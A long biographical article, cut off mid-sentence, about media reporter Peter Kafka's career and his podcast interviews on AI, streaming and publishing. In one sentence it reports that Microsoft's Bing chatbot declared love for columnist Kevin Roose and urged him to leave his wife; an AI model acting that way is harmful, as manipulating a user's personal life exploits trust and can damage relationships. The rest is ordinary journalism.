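# Peter Kafka: his career as a media and technology reporter, and his coverage of AI

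## Reporting jobs from Forbes to Business Insider

Peter Kafka is an American business journalist who has reported on media and technology companies since 1997. He spent ten years at Forbes, about a year at the start-up that later became Business Insider, and fifteen years at the technology site AllThingsD and its successor, Recode. In January 2024 he became chief correspondent at Business Insider, an online business publication owned by the German publisher Axel Springer. He also hosts Channels, a weekly podcast of long interviews with people who run media and technology companies. Business Insider cut about a quarter of its staff in December 2026, and whether he kept his post is unconfirmed.

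According to his author page at the news site Vox in late 2023, Kafka covered media and technology "and their intersection", from streaming television to "puzzling trends that may or may not be the future". He is not an AI specialist, and he came to AI through that beat, as a reporter on companies rather than computer science.

### Forbes and Silicon Alley Insider

Kafka studied at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. His first job after college was at the Minnesota Real Estate Journal, according to van der Pool's 2013 interview with him, *Peter Kafka of AllThingsD on Tech, Journalism and Sorting through the Noise*. He joined Forbes magazine in 1997 and moved to its website, Forbes.com, in 2005, according to a speaker biography from Digital Content Next, a trade association of online publishers.

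That biography mentions only one interview from the Forbes years, with Steve Williams, the professional wrestler who performed as Stone Cold Steve Austin. According to it, Kafka "may have been the first national business reporter" to interview him. The line reads as half a joke, and the "may" is probably deliberate. Still, a wrestler is a sensible subject for a business magazine if the reporter treats entertainment as an industry, as Kafka has continued to do.

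In 2007 Kafka became the first hire at Silicon Alley Insider, a site named after New York's internet business district, and worked there as managing editor. He left before it grew into Business Insider, and by 2008 he was writing for AllThingsD.

### AllThingsD and the pace of technology news

AllThingsD, short for All Things Digital, was a technology news site that started inside The Wall Street Journal in 2007. Its two best-known journalists were Kara Swisher and Walt Mossberg. It also ran conferences, which were profitable according to an article by Benton (2024) in Nieman Lab, Harvard's site about the news business.

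From 2011, Kafka produced and hosted AllThingsD's Dive into Media conferences while still reporting. Media conferences need speakers from among the executives that media reporters cover, so a reporter who wants them back next year has some reason to go easy on them. It is hard to judge how much this affected his coverage at AllThingsD, but a story he wrote about a later conference, in 2023, suggests that he did not feel obliged to flatter the guests.

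By December 2013 he was a senior editor at the site, writing between one and four stories a day. When van der Pool asked him how technology journalism had changed since 1997, he said "the pace is much faster". When he started, people covered the news in print magazines, but by 2013 it was online and on phones, and the news cycle ran nearly around the clock.

Kafka mostly didn't prize speed. He told van der Pool that being first was very important at the wire services, but that most readers of other publications did not care who had a story first. At those publications, he thought it mattered more to add something for the reader, which to him meant a smart take on the right story. He thought a lot about what not to cover. He judged stories by instinct, asking himself whether he would click on one and, if he did, whether he would find it interesting.

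The same test explains his complaint about public relations people, whose usual business, as he saw it, was to bring him things that they and their clients thought important and the rest of the world did not. Dressing up the pitch made no difference. (He was speaking to the blog of InkHouse, a public relations firm.)

He was just as sceptical about Twitter, though he was very active on it and enjoyed it. He used it to find out what other people were writing about, but thought news organisations could easily overrate it. Sometimes he felt he had accomplished a lot in a day, then realised he had only been tweeting. He told van der Pool he was "very unlikely to find a good story on Twitter", and he still found his stories by calling sources and taking meetings. He thought it was worth making articles easier to share, but not spending too much time on it, because readers would pass along an interesting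 and important story by themselves.

All of this is Kafka's own account of his habits, and reporters tend to describe themselves as independent of publicists and indifferent to clicks. Readers can partly check it against his later work.

### Recode and Vox

Swisher and Mossberg left the Journal in 2013 to start Recode, their own version of the site, with its own conferences. Two years later they sold it to Vox Media, a digital publishing company. Vox Media made Recode a section of Vox.com, its general news site, in 2019 and retired the name in 2023. Benton, who traced these changes, wrote that few digital news outlets had a more complicated brand history. He counted Kafka, who had spent fifteen years at the site's various versions, among its longest-serving people.

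Kafka's work stayed fairly similar through the changes of owner. At Recode he was senior correspondent and also produced Code Media, the site's conference on the media business. He was still a senior correspondent at Vox in late 2023. During those years he added a weekly newsletter, Kafka on Media, and in 2016 the interview podcast Recode Media, the forerunner of Channels.

In "Disney wants to invest in Major League Baseball's video streaming company", a story from his Vox Media years, Kafka cited unnamed sources to report that Disney was in advanced talks to take an equity stake in BAM Tech, a video technology business that baseball's digital arm had been trying to spin off. He interpreted the talks to mean that Disney wanted to own the technology for selling video directly to viewers. This is close to the method he had described in 2013, which combined facts he got by calling people with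 his interpretation of them.

Other stories explained how the media industry was organised. The Benton Institute's *Peter Kafka*, a page of summaries from a nonprofit that follows communications policy, includes "Here's who owns everything in Big Media today", from around when Disney completed its purchase of 21st Century Fox in 2019. The piece starts with the old arrangement, in which studios made films and shows and sold them to pay-television distributors, who sold them to the public. Netflix changed this by buying from the studios, making its own programmes as well, and selling both directly to viewers. Older media companies merged partly to compete, and distributors such as AT&T, which had bought Time Warner, became media companies themselves. An earlier piece on the same page covered the contest for Fox, giving both Comcast's case for owning the business and Fox's reasons for preferring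 Disney.

Kafka also gave this kind of explanation on WNYC, New York's public radio station. The station's page *Peter Kafka* lists an October 2019 appearance about the launches of Apple TV+ and Disney+. It also lists one in July 2020 with his Recode colleague Rani Molla, about the Netflix season of Land of the Giants, a Vox podcast series on large technology companies. He also hosted the season on Apple.

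By 2022, Kafka was covering some media businesses that had looked like the industry's future a year or two earlier. In "The newsletter boom is over. What's next?" he described the excitement around Substack, a service that lets writers sell newsletters by subscription, as over, but found that many publishers were still investing in newsletters. He was writing a weekly one himself. Another 2022 story returned to media ownership and what owners may want. John Malone, a billionaire who admired Fox News, owned part of CNN, and CNN's new mandate matched his views.

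The fullest set of Kafka's headlines comes from his last months at Vox. Four of the ten stories on his author page are about Twitter or social media, and three of those argue that the obvious culprit was at least partly blameless. "Elon Musk didn't kill Twitter" goes back to the company's beginnings to explain who did. In another, Kafka argues that even Musk could not fully wreck the service's main strength, which Kafka took to be making fun of what is on television. In the third, he argues that Musk and other platform owners were not entirely to blame for misinformation about the Israel-Hamas war. Editors often write the headlines, but all three stories doubt the popular explanation. Kafka's coverage of product announcements was similarly skeptical. According to one summary, Apple was going to sell $3,500 headsets the next year and "still hasn't said why".

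Linda Yaccarino, then Twitter's chief executive, spoke in 2023 at Code, the company's main technology conference, and Kafka's headline described her appearance as "wild" and "combative". He wrote that Yaccarino had once sold television advertising, and that selling Elon Musk was a different matter. The article does not read like publicity for the event, though one article cannot show how he treated every speaker over twelve years.

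Two of the ten stories concern AI. One is a conversation with Charlie Brooker, the creator of the television series *Black Mirror*. In the other, Kafka and Sara Morrison asked what would happen to the safety mission of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, after Sam Altman returned as its head. An attempt to remove him in November 2023 had failed.

### The return to Business Insider

Business Insider announced on 21 November 2023 that it had rehired Kafka as chief correspondent. *Kafka returning to Business Insider* (Roush, 2023) includes the statement from Nicholas Carlson, the site's global editor in chief. Carlson recalled that Kafka had told him in the summer of 2007 to come and work for Silicon Alley Insider, but was "off to other things" by the time Carlson joined. For years afterwards, Carlson said, people would tell him the site was great and then ask where Kafka had gone.

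Kafka's stated beat at Business Insider was much the same as his previous one. MediaPost's *Peter Kafka Named Chief Correspondent Of 'Business Insider'* listed streaming wars, tech battles and the transformation of media. CNN's Oliver Darcy, in an item that Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading* (2023) carried, reported that Kafka would leave Vox Media in December and start his new job in early January. Between those dates, Business Insider's parent company, Axel Springer, signed a content deal with OpenAI, one of the companies on his beat.

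A March 2024 Business Insider newsletter, reposted on a blog as *BI's new chief correspondent* (2024), introduced Kafka to subscribers and mentioned three early columns. They covered why the problem with Google's AI model Gemini would be so hard to fix, Jon Stewart's return to a "broken TV landscape", and the billions that Facebook's owner Meta had spent on closing offices and cutting jobs. When his podcast returned under its new name that September, Kafka told Axios in *Peter Kafka's podcast returns to Vox Media* (2024) that he would keep writing full time for Business Insider.

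It is harder to establish whether Kafka still works at Business Insider at the end of 2026. An undated biography at Digital Content Next gives his title as chief correspondent and mentions Channels, so it is no older than September 2024. He was still hosting the podcast on 11 September 2026, the date of his interview with the magazine executive Nicholas Thompson, *The Atlantic’s CEO on AI, Billionaire Owners, and Moonlighting as a Creator*. But Kafka owns the podcast and makes it with Vox Media, so a new episode is not evidence that he still works at Business Insider.

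The job cuts came on 2 December 2026. *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) connected them with the loss of search traffic to AI answers, and *Business Insider Hit With 3rd Round of Layoffs This Year* (Katz, 2026) counted them as the third round in twelve months. Christian Baesler, who had become chief executive in June, gave his reasons in memos reproduced in *Business Insider layoffs* (Roush, 2026). He wrote that search engines and social platforms were sending less reliable traffic, and that AI was answering more and more questions directly. He said original reporting, expertise and "journalists people seek out and trust" would hold their value.

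Baesler planned to build the site around what he called franchises, each covering one subject and led by named journalists. He listed seven, on subjects that include AI, hedge funds and venture capital, along with a daily flagship called BI Today. Kafka leads none of them, though none is specifically about the media business. Baesler promised more franchises within months, kept media among the subjects the newsroom would cover, and planned a new premium subscription for early 2027 with reporting on technology, media and finance.

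Katie Notopoulos, a senior correspondent who wrote about business, technology and culture, lost her job the same day, according to Roush (2026) in *Senior correspondent Notopoulous among the BI layoffs*. Her beat overlapped with Kafka's, but her departure does not show what happened to him.

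## The interview podcast, from Recode Media to Channels

The format of Kafka's weekly podcast hardly changed when Recode Media became Channels. He talks to one guest, or to two in separate halves, usually for 35 minutes to an hour. According to the Vox Media Podcast Network's catalogue page for the show, *Channels with Peter Kafka*, the median episode lasts 44 minutes, and the feed held 581 episodes by mid-May 2026. The busiest year was 2019, with 69 episodes.

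Most guests are executives, founders or fellow reporters. Executives explain and defend their own companies, while reporters and Wall Street analysts explain companies they don't work for. Kafka invites some of these reporters and analysts back for years. Lucas Shaw of Bloomberg, for instance, regularly comes on in December to review the year in media.

When the show returned in 2024, Axios told listeners to expect senior executives. By the autumn of 2026 there were fewer of them. The podcast directory Moon FM describes eleven episodes released between 11 September and 18 November 2026, and only two of the guests named run media companies: Barry Diller, head of the company formerly called IAC, and Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic. Most of the others are reporters, authors and analysts, so Channels listeners often hear about a company from people who cover it.

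Kafka records some interviews on stage. He interviewed John Stankey, then head of WarnerMedia, at Recode's Code Media conference in 2019, and Jay Graber of the social network Bluesky at Web Summit Vancouver in May 2025. He recorded the Diller interview at Long Play, an event run by his employer, Business Insider. It was released on 4 November 2026, four weeks before the December job cuts.

Kafka often writes the episode descriptions in the first person and gives his own opinion in them, separately from the guest's. Introducing an executive from a cryptocurrency wallet company in May 2025, he wrote in the Vox Media Podcast Network's listing that he remained "confused and skeptical about crypto" but was open to hearing from people who were passionate about it. He wrote about Bluesky that he had rolled his eyes when Twitter announced the project in 2019, because he did not understand what it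 was for.

### Leaving Vox Media and coming back

David Remnick, the editor of The New Yorker, was Kafka's first guest on Recode Media in 2016. The show stayed with Vox Media for more than seven years, until Kafka left for Business Insider.

Kafka at first planned to take the podcast with him. According to the announcement of his hiring, which Roush reported, it would move to Morning Brew, a newsletter and podcast company that Axel Springer also owned. The last Recode Media episode, a review of the year with Shaw titled "That's a wrap (for now)", came out on 7 December. Its description, preserved in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Channels with Peter Kafka*, asked listeners to stay subscribed and said the show would return in 2024 with a new name and "a new corporate daddy".

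After nine months without an episode, the show returned on 11 September 2024 as Channels, with Vox Media still its parent company. Remnick was again the first guest. Anyone who still followed Recode Media got Channels automatically, so Kafka did not have to find an audience from scratch.

It is unclear why the Morning Brew plan fell through. In *More Pubs Should Explore Kafka-Like Deals*, an article for the trade publication A Media Operator, Donnelly was not surprised that Business Insider did not want to run the podcast, since as far as he could tell it had no active shows at the time. That is a reasonable guess about Business Insider, but he does not discuss Morning Brew, which did have podcasts.

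### Who owns the show

Under the 2024 arrangement, Kafka owns Channels, and Vox Media produces it, distributes it and sells its advertising, although Vox Media competes with Kafka's full-time employer. Kafka negotiated the ownership with Jim Bankoff, Vox Media's chief executive. When Axios asked why he had picked Vox Media over other partners, he said it mattered to have "an established operation that doesn't just tolerate podcasts, but embraces them" and knows how to make money from them.

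Benton, writing for Nieman Lab, thought the deal was a fitting end to Recode's story. Swisher and Mossberg had been among the first prominent journalists to set up their own businesses outside the companies where they made their names, and a decade later Kafka was doing something similar. Benton was interested in how ordinary this had become, writing that it "barely makes a ripple" when a reporter works full time for one media company and licenses a show to its competitor.

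Donnelly was more interested in who gains from the deal. On his own, Kafka would have needed an editor and a new feed, and he would have had to sell advertising, which Donnelly thought might be unethical for a working reporter. Vox Media handled all three. In return, it got revenue from a show it had not been running. Donnelly suspected it took on little risk, because Business Insider was paying Kafka's salary. The danger for Vox Media is that the show becomes a hit and its owner takes it elsewhere, as the podcaster Alex Cooper did when she left Barstool Sports for Spotify in 2021. Donnelly would still take the deal, reasoning that some years of revenue are better than none.

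The partner has since been sold. In May 2026 James Murdoch, Rupert Murdoch's younger son, agreed to buy about half of Vox Media, including the podcast network. The companies did not disclose the price, but Fortune (2026) repeated a New York Times report that it was more than $300 million. Lupa Systems (2026), James Murdoch's holding company, announced on 8 July that the purchase was complete and that Bankoff would run the new company under the Vox Media name. Kafka owns Channels, so the show was presumably not part of the sale.

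The sale did bring the show's business closer to the subjects it covers. Kafka has covered the Murdochs repeatedly, including in an episode on Rupert's retirement in September 2023 and part of another on Donald Trump's libel suit against him in July 2025. Around the time of the deal, he also interviewed Bankoff, his own business partner, about why Bankoff was selling.

### Streaming, news, sports and platforms

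Kafka returns most often to streaming and Hollywood, and over the years his focus has shifted from which companies will win to how much of the business will survive. In November 2019 he asked Stankey about his plans for HBO Max, which was about to launch. In April 2022 he and the analyst Michael Nathanson discussed why Wall Street was no longer satisfied with streaming unless it was profitable. In July 2025 he wrote that pay television was in permanent decline and that whatever replaced it looked unlikely to earn as much. He then followed the sale of Warner Bros. Discovery for most of a year. LanguaTalk's *Channels with Peter Kafka* lists episodes on Netflix's agreement to buy the company (5 December 2025) and Netflix's withdrawal in favour of Paramount (27 February 2026). By 30 September he was asking what Paramount's David Ellison would do with the company.

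Kafka likes to ask guests from the news business how much money their outlets make. In September 2021, Tom Ley took him through the finances of Defector, a staff-owned sports and culture site. In October 2024, he talked to Matt Yglesias, a former Vox colleague whose three-person newsletter was grossing about $1.4 million a year. Three weeks later, his guest was Emma Tucker, the editor of The Wall Street Journal. She had cut jobs and made the headlines punchier, and Kafka noted that the approach had critics and that subscriptions were up 7% in a year.

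His sports episodes are mainly about television, because live games are among the few programmes that still draw a mass audience. In March 2025 he asked the sports business reporter John Ourand what happens to sports if the television business that pays for them shrinks. He interviewed Jimmy Pitaro, who runs ESPN, that August, and in January 2026 he and the writer Chuck Klosterman discussed how football's dominance might end. Gambling is the other recurring subject. Kafka devoted an episode to legal sports betting in January 2022, after New Yorkers bet $600 million in the first week, and discussed it again in February 2025 with the author Michael Lewis, who was worried about the boom.

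Executives from the large technology platforms have appeared on the show since its early years. Jack Dorsey, who then ran Twitter, was a guest in September 2018, according to LanguaTalk, and Neal Mohan of YouTube was the second guest on Channels. In May 2025 Kafka interviewed both Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Tim Sweeney, whose company Epic Games makes *Fortnite*. Sweeney had spent five years fighting Apple in court over its App Store fees and rules, and a federal judge had just ruled for him. He estimated that the fight had cost $1 billion in lost revenue. Kafka joked that the rules had better be important, since he had been covering them for nearly 15 years.

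He has also tried on Meta's latest glasses every September since the relaunch. In 2024, after trying the first pair, a prototype, he thought Mark Zuckerberg was getting very close to putting a computer on people's faces. In 2026 he tried a $1,300 pair that he found much lighter and cheaper than Apple's headset, but he still asked what he was supposed to do with them.

### Land of the Giants

Kafka hosted three seasons of Land of the Giants, each about a single company. He hosted the 2020 Netflix season with Rani Molla, and the credits in the Webby Awards' *Land of the Giants* list them as co-hosts. Radio and Podcast's *Land of the Giants* names him as the presenter of "The Apple Revolution". He hosted the third, "The Twitter Fantasy", in the autumn of 2023. His Vox author page, *Peter Kafka*, lists only two seasons because it predates the Twitter one.

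Other people hosted the remaining seasons of *Land of the Giants*. Jason Del Rey hosted the first, on Amazon, according to Discover Pods' *Hosts Peter Kafka and Rani Molla dish on Season 2*. The Vox Media Podcast Network announced Shirin Ghaffary and Alex Kantrowitz as hosts of the Google season, and cur.at's *Land of the Giants* credits the Tesla season to Tamara Warren and Patrick George. The Disney season came out in 2024, after Kafka had left.

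The four-episode Twitter season of the Vox Media Podcast Network's *Land of the Giants* is about why Twitter had so much more cultural and political influence than its size would suggest. According to the feed's descriptions, the first episode starts with founders who were not sure what they had made. The second, which Kafka hosted with Lauren Goode, covers how users invented the retweet and the hashtag and built communities such as Black Twitter, and how some of them then used the same tools to harass people. The third is about Trump's use of the service, and the fourth is about Elon Musk, who bought it in what the feed calls "the world's most expensive impulse purchase". Musk's late appearance is consistent with Kafka's Vox article arguing that Musk did not kill Twitter.

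### How many episodes concern AI

Kafka had already covered AI on Recode Media, including in two episodes on the firing and return of OpenAI's Sam Altman in November 2023. This count covers only Channels, from 11 September 2024 to 18 November 2026. An episode counts if its title or the show's description of it mentions AI, an AI model or a company whose main business is AI. Repeats count as episodes, but the trailer does not. An April 2026 episode about Altman also counts, although its title doesn't mention OpenAI. The titles come from LanguaTalk, Moon FM and, for summer 2026, Deezer's *Channels with Peter Kafka*.

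| Year | Episodes | Concerning AI | Share | Share by title alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, from 11 September | 15 | 1 | 7% | 0% |
| 2025 | 56 | 9 | 16% | 13% |
| 2026, to 18 November | 47 | 14 | 30% | 28% |

These figures are probably too low. From mid-August 2025 to August 2026 the count is based on titles, and an episode with a title such as "What Happens To Media When The Web Goes Away" may well discuss AI. The lists also omit about two weeks around the start of September 2026. The podcast app Metacast has a copy of the Vox Media Podcast Network's list with summaries written by the app, which mention AI in five more episodes from 2025, including interviews with the head of Twitch and an advertising executive. Adding them would raise that year's share to 25%, much closer to 2026's.

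The increase within 2026 is sharper than the yearly figures show. None of the year's first 16 titles, up to 8 April, mentions AI. Six of the next 20 episodes count as AI episodes, as do eight of the 11 from 11 September onward, or seven if judged by title alone. Even in those 11, AI usually shares the time with another subject, such as Netflix's layoffs or the Ellison family's media holdings. Only two, one on shopping agents and one on the future of work, are entirely about AI.

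## Interviews on AI's promise, its risks and the companies building it

Kafka's most concentrated work on AI came before Channels existed. In April and May 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he devoted three episodes of Recode Media to the subject, about two and a half hours in all. He had discussed AI with the analyst Benedict Evans that March, but as one of several topics. In the series he tried to start from the beginning. He wrote in the first episode's description that AI had captured Silicon Valley's imagination "seemingly overnight", and that amid the excitement it was hard to tell what was going on.

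### The 2023 series

The first episode, *AI is the future! AI is a fraud. Let's debate* (2023), came out on 20 April. Kafka asked what the technology was, how Silicon Valley planned to change the world with it, and what had "a bunch of smart people very worried". Joshua Browder, who had dropped out of a computer science degree at Stanford, spoke first about trying to get an AI lawyer into court. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, then made the case for a bright future with AI. The last guest was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom Kafka introduced as a "hype-deflator". Marcus thought Silicon Valley's giants were already scaling up a flawed technology, with potentially dangerous consequences.

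None of the three thought AI was a fraud. Marcus believed in it but objected to the kind companies were selling and how fast they were spreading it. He and Scott could both be partly right, since a product that makes serious mistakes can still be useful. Kafka interviewed them separately, Scott for about 20 minutes and then Marcus for 26, so Scott had no chance to reply.

Kafka's later interviews gave each of them some support. Three years later, the programmer Paul Ford told him that AI was writing good code in large quantities, and Kafka told Ford that ChatGPT had just given him the wrong time for a train. The conversations with Browder, Scott and Marcus were also rereleased on another podcast feed on 30 May 2023, as the Memorial Day special *How worried—or excited—should we be about AI?* (New York Magazine, 2023).

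"Inside the AI Gold Rush", released on 27 April, was about investment in AI. According to the episode description on Metacast, investors were expected to put $43 billion into AI that year. Kafka asked whether individual start-ups would profit from the boom or whether the winners would be "the same handful of big, established companies". He put the question to Renate Nyborg, a former head of the dating app Tinder who was launching an AI start-up and had seen the rush for funding first-hand, and to Dror Berman, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Innovation Endeavors. Both knew the market well and stood to gain a good deal if start-ups succeeded.

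The answer so far is mixed. By April 2026 Kafka was quoting a value of $852 billion for OpenAI and about the same for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so at least two start-ups had done extremely well. But when he asked the question, OpenAI was already the best-known company in the field and had Microsoft as its main backer. Its success is weak evidence of how the smaller companies that Nyborg and Berman were starting or funding would do.

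In the last episode, on 4 May, Kafka asked how worried or excited people should be about AI. He wrote that it was "amazing… or terrifying, depending on who you ask". His first guest was Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times. Roose had published a long conversation in which the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. He told Kafka why the exchange had changed how he thought about the technology. Kafka then turned to Google, which he thought had "everything to lose here".

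That remark about Google as a business is firmer than anything Kafka wrote about the technology itself. He described AI as provoking "strong, almost existential reactions", but in the descriptions he left it to his guests to argue whether people were right to be frightened.

### Sam Altman and OpenAI

Six months later, on Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company at the centre of the boom, removed Sam Altman as chief executive in what Fortune (2023) called a "sudden and mostly unexplained exit". The board had this power because the founders had set up OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab, with a board responsible for making sure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all humanity. By Monday, according to Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, Microsoft had hired Altman and more than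 500 employees were threatening to follow him there. Two days later, Altman was set to return to his old job under a different board, as the Los Angeles Times' *Five days of chaos* (2023) reported.

Kafka brought Roose back for an episode about Altman's firing. His first guest on the next episode, on 29 November, was Alex Heath of The Verge, a technology site owned by Vox Media. According to the episode's description in My Podcast Data, Altman returned "with more power than ever before". Heath explained where things stood and what might happen next. He also described how covering the story without sleep had left him tired enough to mistake alcohol for water. Danielle Coffey, who heads a trade group for news publishers, was the guest in the second half.

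In an explainer for Vox, Kafka and Sara Morrison asked what would now happen to OpenAI's safety mission. The question was sensible because the board's strongest power was to dismiss the chief executive, and it had dismissed Altman and had to take him back within a week. Any later board that wanted to stop him over safety would remember that. But the directors had barely explained their decision, and at the time no outsider could be sure that safety was the reason for it.

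Kafka returned to Altman in April 2026, when he interviewed Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had just published a 16,000-word article in The New Yorker, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" In a conversation for the legal site Lawfare that month, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed the article's coverage of possible fraud, OpenAI's handling of safety, and the national security questions raised by Altman's dealings in the Gulf.

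The two reporters also discussed OpenAI's founding, which is relevant to what Kafka and Morrison had asked. In *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, from The New Yorker's radio programme with WNYC Studios, Farrow said that Altman had been optimistic about technology in general, then noticed that many leaders in the industry, including Elon Musk, were becoming "more apocalyptic" about AI. Marantz added that the scientists most capable of building advanced AI were among those most frightened of it, and that this affected how Altman pitched OpenAI. If they are right, the safety mission was partly a way to recruit people from the start, which would make it less surprising that it gave the board so little protection in 2023. By the time of the programme, Musk, who founded OpenAI with Altman, was suing him and the company.

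Roose, Heath, Farrow and Marantz are all reporters, so these episodes were probably franker than an interview with Altman would have been, but listeners heard OpenAI's side secondhand.

### Whether the boom is a bubble

In 2025 Kafka spent more time on what AI costs. In January he devoted an episode to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model had shaken the American AI industry that week. On the Media's *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron* explained that the model was comparable to those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and far cheaper to make. This was awkward for companies that had justified enormous budgets by saying that good models required them. In August Kafka discussed AI spending with Mike Isaac, a New York Times reporter who had previously been on the show to discuss Uber and tech layoffs.

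In October 2025, Kafka devoted an episode to Ed Zitron's case that the AI boom was a bust. Zitron writes a newsletter, hosts the podcast Better Offline and was among the first people to call AI a bubble. He made the same case a month later for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, in *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025). He and Bateman, the host, debated Wall Street's "unhealthy relationship" with the chip maker Nvidia, among other things. Bateman said trillions of dollars were going into data centres and warned that, if investors had misjudged, they could crash the American stock market and set off a recession.

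The argument depends on whether customers will ever pay enough for AI to cover what companies spend to provide it. Zitron thinks they won't, and that the industry's reply amounts to hoping somebody will work it out. He still held this view in June 2026, when Newcomer's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic* summed up his position as "AI is a bubble that's about to burst".

The bubble had not burst by early December 2026, fourteen months after Zitron spoke to Kafka. Zitron's earlier forecasts also give some reason for doubt. Luu reviewed them in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* and looked closely at a November 2024 talk, which Luu filed under the heading that Meta, Google and Microsoft were dying. Two years later, all three were still among the largest companies in the world.

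So Zitron has been wrong about timing. It is harder to say whether he is wrong about the economics, because high valuations are no evidence against a bubble. In April 2026, Kafka offered Ford his own explanation of those valuations. He said people always mention new products and drug discovery, but investors were also counting on AI to "take away a bunch of cost". Much of that cost is wages, so if he is right, investors are counting partly on the job losses that workers fear.

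### Paul Ford on AI that writes software

Kafka made that remark in *AI Can Make Software Now. That Changes Everything, with Paul Ford* (2026), an episode of Channels released on 29 April. He introduced it as "vibe coding for dummies", referring to himself as the dummy. Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. Ford is a programmer and writer best known for "What Is Code?", a 2015 Bloomberg Businessweek cover story that explained software to managers. He co-founded a firm that builds software with AI, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, although he declined to make predictions for much of the interview.

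Ford explained that most of the world's software is dull and made to order, such as programs that track a department store's orders or a container ship's contents. Companies pay consultants a great deal for it, and many of the projects fail. A couple of years earlier, he had watched AI translate very old code into modern code. The results were useful but usually full of bugs.

The change came around November 2025, with improvements to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Ford, Anthropic had the tool think for longer and review its work more times, and paired it with a slightly smarter model, but didn't radically change the underlying language model. These small changes let it write fairly good code in bulk. Personal projects that Ford had put off for ten years took him a weekend.

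Kafka kept comparing the tools to office workers. He had thought of the earlier ones as an intern whose work somebody has to check. He said the new one was more than a first-year associate: "That's several levels up."

Kafka was most persistent about jobs. Ford said that bosses ask him whether they can lay off their whole engineering team, and that the answer is no. "Or not yet," said Kafka. Ford rejected that too, saying nobody knew. Kafka then brought up the valuations. Ford agreed that investors were counting on lower costs, but he thought they too readily believed stories in which one side's gain is another's loss. He said that shares in the design software companies Figma and Adobe had dropped when Anthropic released a design tool, but that nobody had given up Photoshop and consultants were busier than ever. When Ford attributed some layoffs to earlier overhiring, Kafka suggested that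 companies might also have stopped hiring new graduates, and Ford agreed.

Kafka also wanted to know whether any of this was for people like him. He had last touched code in the mid-1980s, and friends kept telling him to try making something, but he couldn't think what. When he asked ChatGPT, it suggested renaming his file folders. Ford told him not to worry, since a reporter doesn't need to see the world as a set of "software-shaped problems". Ford expected office workers to ask the programs they already use for whatever they need, such as a weekly report from the sales management software Salesforce. He was certain this was coming and thought it would change more than coding itself.

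Ford worried more about driverless cars and robots than about language models. On his way to the studio he had cycled behind a Waymo, one of the driverless cars then on trial in New York. It relies on a world model, a system that represents how physical things behave. Ford loves Waymos but called them "a real job muncher". He guessed that language models would create roughly as much work as they replaced. The only science-fiction scenario he thought the world was not ready for was robots that could take over all manufacturing. He said this in April 2026 and gave no dates, so it is too early to judge his predictions.

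Later episodes in 2026 covered narrower topics. In May Kafka interviewed Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic about internet culture. According to the notes to *The Internet's Let-It-Rip Era, With The Atlantic's Charlie Warzel*, they touched on AI-detection software, YouTube's approach to AI-generated material, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In June he talked to Nilay Patel, the editor of The Verge, about Apple's AI.

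### Kafka's own view of the risks

Kafka shares more of his own opinions in the Ford interview than in his descriptions of the 2023 series, partly because he had become a regular ChatGPT user. Business Insider had pushed him to use it much more, and after about a year he was comfortable with it. He found some of its output good, some passable and something he could improve, and some "bad and or wrong".

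ChatGPT had planned a train trip for Kafka with the wrong departure time, which he caught only because he checked. He was annoyed that after a year of constant use he still had to tell it to look at the actual timetable. Ford said the fault was inherent in the technology and very hard to fix, and that the remedy was to give the model the real timetable and ask it to interpret that. Ford had made a similar mistake when he asked Google's Gemini for links without telling it to search the web, and got about 20 Bloomberg addresses that did not exist.

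Kafka then asked whether he could trust AI to be as accurate as a person, even at a job like indexing documents. Ford cited the technologist Laurie Voss's rule that AI gives good results when it condenses text and unpredictable ones when it has to make text up. That is useful advice, but a reporter would also need to know how often the summaries are wrong.

Kafka thought there was "probably a good case" that AI was affecting entry-level work at consulting and law firms, where people spend their first years on drudgery. He said work that consisted of searching the web and pasting the results was "not as safe as it used to be". He also raised the fear that AI makes people duller. A student who has it write a book report misses the point, he said, because "you did actually need to read the book". Ford thought programmers were used to shortcuts, but conceded that many felt they were getting dumber.

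Kafka was scornful of "token maxing". Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process and that AI companies charge for, and some employers had begun to reward staff for using as many as possible and to boast about the totals. Kafka thought this was clearly a way to look busy and "might be counterproductive". He could think of several media companies, which he did not name, that were eager to use AI but had no well-thought-out plan for it. He had some sympathy for them, because he thought waiting for AI to take over the business was also bad.

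These are a business reporter's worries about wages, errors and waste. In the Ford interview, Kafka gave no opinion on whether people could lose control of advanced AI. A fear of this kind helped lead to OpenAI's founding. He asked Ford how to talk to somebody who feels uneasy about AI without sounding like a spokesman for Musk or Mark Zuckerberg. Ford said most people were trying to work out where they stood. He expected to get yelled at for saying anything positive, but felt obliged to describe the change anyway.

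## Coverage of what AI does to publishers and Hollywood

Kafka has spent his career working for publishers, so he has more at stake in this part of the AI story than in the rest. Business Insider has cut jobs because it lost search traffic, and its owner and Vox Media have both licensed their articles to OpenAI. His interviews on the subject mostly cover three questions: whether publishers should license their work to AI companies or sue them, what publishers can do when Google stops sending them readers, and whether AI can make the work itself.

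### The OpenAI deals at Axel Springer and Vox Media

Axel Springer signed its deal with OpenAI on 13 December 2023. According to OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023), ChatGPT would summarize articles from Business Insider, Politico and the German titles Bild and Welt for its users, including paywalled ones. Each answer would name and link to the source. OpenAI could also use the articles to train its models. The companies did not disclose the price, but Axios' *Axel Springer, OpenAI strike "real-time news" deal for ChatGPT* noted that OpenAI had paid for two years of access in earlier deals.

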